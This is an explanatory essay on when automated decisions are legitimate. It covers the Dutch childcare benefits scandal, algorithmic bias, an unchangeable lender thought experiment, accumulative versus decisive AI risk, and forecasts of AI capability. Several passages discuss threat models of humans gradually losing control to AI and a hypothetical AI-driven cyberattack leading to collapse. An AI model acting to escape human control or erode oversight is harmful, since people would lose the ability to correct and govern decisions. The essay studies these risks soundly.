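A decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it, even when it goes against them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* compares automated decisions with those of a bureaucracy, not a single person. Nobody expects a friend to explain how he chose a restaurant, but a benefits office has to apply known rules, use relevant information and let people challenge the result. Societies impose these duties because officials' decisions are hard to understand and often mistaken, so being hard to understand is no reason to exempt a machine from them.

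On this view, the agency could let software decide the injured driver's claim without a person approving it if Parliament allowed this, the agency published the rules and explained how they served the benefit's purpose, and someone with the authority to change the result heard her if she objected. The public would also need to be able to take the decision back from the software. The requirements are stricter for a government than for a shop because she can't apply for a disability benefit anywhere else. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests using social choice theory to evaluate ways for the public to control AI systems collectively.

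Some administrative lawyers think existing American law already allows a good deal of automation. They compare an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that her thermometer works, but she doesn't have to explain the physics. If an agency could show that its software had a lawful aim and met it at least as well as officials did, a court might accept that as a sufficient reason for the software's decisions. The comparison is weaker when the question itself is disputed, such as how disabled someone must be to deserve support.

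Other critics reject delegation even when the machine is right. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies a similar argument to software, warning that people may be unable to take part in, or even understand, decisions that algorithms make for them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, on ethical as well as legal grounds, so a more accurate weapon would not fully answer its objection.

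People who judge institutions only by their results would see little point in keeping humans in charge for its own sake if machines produced a kinder and richer society. Adelstein's case for handing high-stakes decisions to AI goes further, because it depends on machines having better values than people do. A test of accuracy can't establish that, since someone must first decide what counts as a right answer.

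The two sides differ most clearly over voting. In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, the law professor Frazier imagines a state that builds a digital copy of each citizen from her social media, tax returns and viewing habits, and lets the copy fill in her ballot. If the copy always votes as she would have, then for someone who cares only about results, the election has lost nothing and turnout has improved. But the citizen did not have to hear opposing arguments or ask herself whether she had changed her mind. A government that can predict every ballot perfectly also has little reason to wait for her to vote.

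## How the concern differs from bias in today's systems

Most public criticism of automated decisions is about algorithmic bias, which is systematic error or unequal treatment by an automated system that disadvantages a group of people, such as women or foreigners. It already harms people whom courts and journalists can identify. A gradual loss of people's say over decisions would affect nearly everyone, and most of the predicted harm hasn't happened. Solving one problem wouldn't necessarily solve the other.

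### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. Its tax authority pays first and checks later, which leaves the scheme open to fraud. From 2011 the authority focused more and more on catching fraud, partly because politicians wanted it to.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began to use a "risk classification model" that scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their payments and investigated them. Officials could not see why an application had received its score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

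A hypothetical example shows how such a factor can make a group look guilty. Suppose 90,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign parents apply, and 5 per cent of each group make a mistake. The model sends officials 4 per cent of the Dutch files and 20 per cent of the foreign ones. Within each group, it picks files no better than chance. Officials then find 180 mistakes by Dutch parents and 100 by foreign parents. Per head, the records show five times as many mistakes by foreign parents, although both groups make them at the same rate. A model that learns from those records could rate foreign parents as riskier still.

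For parents who were selected, a missing signature or a late payment could lead the authority to label them fraudsters and demand a large sum back at once. Amnesty International reports that the fraud operation had to seize enough money to cover its own costs, which gave the authority a reason to take money whether or not an accusation was right. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some families lost their homes, and some couples divorced.

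*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to choose whom to check, and admitted two years later that this answer was incomplete. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government offered victims fixed compensation. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the model's use of nationality and other misuse of nationality data.

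The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has continued to supervise the tax authority. Its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the authority to test its automated selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions. The authority sent a plan that December, and the regulator assessed it in February 2026.

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Harsh laws and officials who ignored warnings caused much of the harm, so a model without the nationality factor would have spread the same treatment more evenly. People took part in these decisions throughout and didn't prevent the discrimination, but journalists, members of parliament, the regulator and others outside the tax authority were able to expose it and force a change.

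### Comparing the two harms

| | Algorithmic bias | Gradual loss of human say |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | Members of particular groups | Nearly everyone, including people whom the systems treat well |
| When? | Now | Mostly over years or decades to come |
| What evidence exists? | Case files, audits and court rulings | Theory, experiments on reviewers and some partial cases |
| Can people undo it? | Often in part | Perhaps not, if nobody has the skill or authority left |
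| What would remedy it? | Testing for unequal results, changing the system, compensating victims | Keeping people able to judge results, change the rules and take decisions back |

The contrast is less sharp in practice. A Dutch family can be repaid but can't recover the years it spent in debt. The first people to lose any say over a decision are often those whom bias harms, because organisations meet less resistance when they automate decisions about people who can't afford a lawyer.

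The two concerns also differ in the kind of evidence available. An auditor can test a model for bias by running the same application through it twice, changing only the nationality, and comparing the scores. No comparable test can show whether a country has lost a little of its ability to govern itself.

### A fair lender that nobody can change

To separate this concern from bias, imagine a country where one lender's software decides every loan. The software predicts defaults as accurately as anyone could and is fair to every group.

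"Fair" has several meanings here. One is that borrowers with a 10 per cent risk score default 10 per cent of the time, whichever group they belong to. Another is that the average score among borrowers who will repay is the same in every group, and so is the average among those who will default. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that an imperfect score can't meet both conditions if the groups default at different rates. So suppose that all groups default at the same rate and the lender's scores meet both conditions.

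Suppose also that no employee, regulator or court can change the lender's rules. The woman with the delivery business applies and gets her van. A few years later, the shops in her town are closing. Most residents would accept slightly higher interest rates if new shops could borrow more easily. The software refuses to lend to new shops because one in four fails to repay, and the rules allow at most one in six.

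The lender is not biased, since it refuses new shops whoever owns them, and its forecast is correct. The residents place a different value on a lively high street than the lender's decisions reflect, and they have no way to influence those decisions. Better data would not help them, because the dispute is about what the lender should aim for.

The thought experiment works only if the lender has no rivals. If the residents could borrow from a local bank instead, a lender with fixed rules would be a nuisance at most. The same is true of the wider argument, because a single system that can't be changed does little harm while people can avoid it or pass a law against it.

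Some people might have good reason to prefer a lender that nobody can change. A minority whom loan officers had mistreated for generations could fear that anyone with access to the rules would bring the old treatment back. Countries protect some rights from ordinary majorities for a similar reason. But those protections can usually still be changed with difficulty, such as by a two-thirds vote, when circumstances no longer fit the rule, while the lender in the example can't be changed at all.

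Whether the bias complaint has been resolved also depends on how broadly someone defines it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists imbalances of power, alongside bias and inequality, among the concerns that people associate with AI ethics. Someone with that broader view could call the lender unjust even if it treated applicants equally. A regulator that tested only for unequal treatment would still approve the system.

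### Could removing bias speed the removal of people?

Bias is one of the main reasons courts and voters object to automated decisions, so fixing it could remove an obstacle to full automation. Suppose a bank makes 100,000 loan decisions a year and pays £10 for an officer to check each one. The checks cost £1 million and prevent £1.5 million in expected fines and compensation for discriminatory refusals, so the bank keeps its officers. If the developer then removes most of the bias and the checks prevent only £300,000 in such losses, the bank can save £700,000 a year by dropping the checks.

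This change helps applicants who used to suffer discrimination. But the officers may also have noticed forged documents or a customer in distress, and the bank loses these benefits if it never counted them.

Campaigns against bias can also help keep people in control of automated decisions when they lead to stronger institutions. Amnesty International asked the Dutch government to ban the use of nationality data in risk scores and the use of self-learning algorithms in public decisions with legal effect. It also asked for a public register of algorithms, independent oversight, and human rights assessments before and during use. These measures require people who understand the systems and have the authority to stop them. The Dutch regulator's work also broadened, from an inquiry into nationality data to questions about whether selection tools leave people enough of a role.

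The effect of correcting bias on the need for human involvement probably depends on the remedy. Deleting a variable and retraining a bank's model makes human review less valuable to the bank, while a law that entitles applicants to reasons and an appeal creates work for people. There is little direct evidence on which effect has been larger.

The two concerns can also lead to opposite decisions. If a caseworker treats foreign claimants badly and a program treats them well, someone who cares only about bias would replace the caseworker with the program. Someone worried about the loss of human control might keep human caseworkers and try to make them fairer, even though some claimants would be treated badly in the meantime.

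### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

People often call bias a near-term problem and the loss of human control a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels combine four different questions:

- **Capabilities:** Does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts:** Do people feel the effects now or far in the future?
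- **Certainty:** How well do researchers understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** How large could the harm be?

Harms from AI differ in how advanced a system they require, how soon they occur and how well documented they are. In the Dutch case, a simple system did well-documented harm straight away. A sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine would be an extreme harm, but it is uncertain and would require far more advanced AI. The gradual loss of human influence over decisions could begin with today's systems, or even simpler ones, though its worst effects might come decades later. Its early stages are fairly well documented, but its end is speculative.

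Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" led researchers to neglect the lasting effects of current technology. They ask, for instance, whether injustices caused by today's algorithms could make inequality permanent. If so, bias could be a long-term problem too. Bristow and colleagues add that "near-term" can belittle people by implying that they are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves.

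The labels also lead people to rebut claims that the other side hasn't made. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which most experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. People could make the same mistake about loss of control. Evidence that AI will improve slowly is a reason to expect the loss later, but it doesn't show that it won't happen.

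### How small harms might add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. On this account, present harms could contribute to a much larger one.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

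A simpler example shows why the loss of the first safeguards may attract little attention. Suppose a country has three ways to discover that a benefits scheme is wrongly accusing people: its own officials, a tribunal and the press. Each discovers half of such failures, independently of the others, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. If software replaces the officials, the country still catches 75 per cent. If people stop using the tribunal, the figure falls to 50 per cent, and if the press stops investigating, it falls to zero. Each loss reduces the share of failures caught by twice as much as the one before, even though all three safeguards were equally good.

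Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's societies are so closely connected that a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. These connections are a reason to expect faster shocks, but they also spread help and information, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks this calls for better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, whereas decisive risk calls for central control of the most advanced AI. The 2040 scenario describes how a collapse could happen but isn't evidence of how likely it is.

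Kasirzadeh also describes a different outcome, a society that stops functioning. In the argument about human decisions, people could lose their say in a society that works very well, with no blackout or riot to mark the change. Her account of the causes still applies, because officials who lose practice, citizens who stop appealing and firms that drop their reviewers can each make the next loss more likely.

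*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related claim that harms from existing AI may magnify other dangers to humanity's survival. It presents itself as a first step and does not estimate the size of the effect.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why gradual harms are harder to study than disasters: no single event draws attention to them, other causes usually contribute, and researchers have to choose what to measure and for how long. For example, if an agency's staff overrule its software less each year, that alone doesn't show whether the software or the staff have changed. Li and colleagues warn that finding no bad answers in a test sample doesn't show that a system is safe for years of use. They also accept that lasting changes can be good, so researchers have to say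 in advance which changes would count as harm.

### Do distant risks draw attention from current victims?

Many researchers who work on bias object to talk of human extinction. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects their reactions to a public statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, said that funding and attention are limited, and that a focus on extinction implies other harms are not happening or don't matter. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and ethics, thought the statement was an attempt to interfere with regulation.

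*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explains how a distant risk can outweigh every other concern. Some philosophers weigh a possible harm by multiplying its size by its probability. If 10 trillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all counts for as much as saving 10 million lives, which outweighs the harm from any benefits scandal. The paper objects that such probabilities are guesses, and that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because they are hard to count. It also argues that warnings about superintelligence suit AI companies because such warnings don't threaten anyone's current profits.

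Sætra and Danaher reply that organisations routinely manage very different risks together. A chemical company, for example, prevents spills this year and plans for when climate policy makes its main product unsellable. They suggest that both camps chart their concerns by likelihood and impact and argue about where each one belongs. They admit that some critics would refuse because those critics see the choice of which risks to chart as political.

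*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates the distraction argument by asking whether the supposed effects are real, whether talk of extinction caused them, and whether they draw effort away from current harms. For example, investment in AI rose while people were discussing extinction, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both. The paper concedes that warnings could distract people if they were entirely abstract and openly played down present harms.

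The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various risks.

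In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and also raised their belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment had one result in the opposite direction, with people rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In that experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

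These results are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But a participant can rate two risks higher at once, whereas a foundation can't give the same €1 million to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The record on these is mixed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered discrimination and privacy as well as extreme dangers, while Britain's AI summit a few days later concentrated on extreme dangers. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on assessing risks in public, disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop discussing an AI "doomsday".

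The dispute applies only partly to the gradual loss of people's say in decisions. Someone can worry about that loss for the sake of people alive today, without counting trillions of future people. Loi and colleagues themselves describe a path from rights violations to weaker democracy and then to a society that can't cope with serious threats, and they complain that people who study the far future neglect this path. Many remedies help with both problems. A caseworker with the time and authority to overturn a decision can protect a wrongly accused parent now and preserve a skill that her agency may need later.

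An agency with money for one new team may still have to choose between auditors who look for bias and caseworkers who keep making decisions without automated help. If the agency is already harming people, the auditors would usually be the better choice.

### How long is the long run?

No forecast gives a date when people will stop making important decisions. Forecasters are usually asked when AI will reach some level of ability, and their answers depend heavily on how that level is defined.

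| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | Pass a set of tests, including a school maths exam and an old video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | Pass harder tests, including a two-hour conversation and assembling a model car | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel (2026) | Outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
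| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's date, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The panel's median member thought that 80 per cent likely. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

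The survey of researchers is older, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but it still shows why wording matters. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' estimates for the two were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, asked when full automation would be feasible and told respondents not to consider when anyone would adopt it.

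Measurements of current AI need similar care. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of under four minutes. In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most METR's tasks can reliably measure.

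A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the 16-hour tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers found that the horizon for 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long. Success half the time means odds of 1 to 1, and 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. In METR's statistical model, making a task five times shorter therefore multiplies the odds of success by about four:

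| Length of task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3.2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 38 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 8 minutes | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

These figures are an extrapolation. Newer models may follow a different curve, and most of METR's tasks involve software, where a program can score the result. But the figures show that a model with a long time horizon can still be far from highly reliable.

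A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful when its work is easy to check. A programmer can test the model's code, discard it if it fails, and try again. A court can't test a sentence that way, and nobody can undo a missile strike. An agency that used a model with a 98.5 per cent success rate on 10,000 disability claims would get 150 of them wrong, and it wouldn't know which. Its staff might still do worse, so the agency would have to compare the model's and the staff's error rates on the same claims, and how much harm their errors do.

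The length of a task is also a poor guide to its stakes. A bail hearing may take ten minutes, far less than the time horizon of the best models. It is difficult because nobody recorded some of the relevant facts and people disagree about what the court should value, and METR's tasks don't test either difficulty.

Even a reliable system has no authority until someone grants it. That can happen long before the system is good enough, as with Robodebt's averaging of incomes, or long after, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. The United Arab Emirates set a two-year deadline for its AI agents without waiting for any forecast to come true. The forecast dates therefore mark roughly when AI's lack of ability might stop being a reason to keep people in a given kind of work. Legislators, employers and voters could remove people earlier or keep them much longer.
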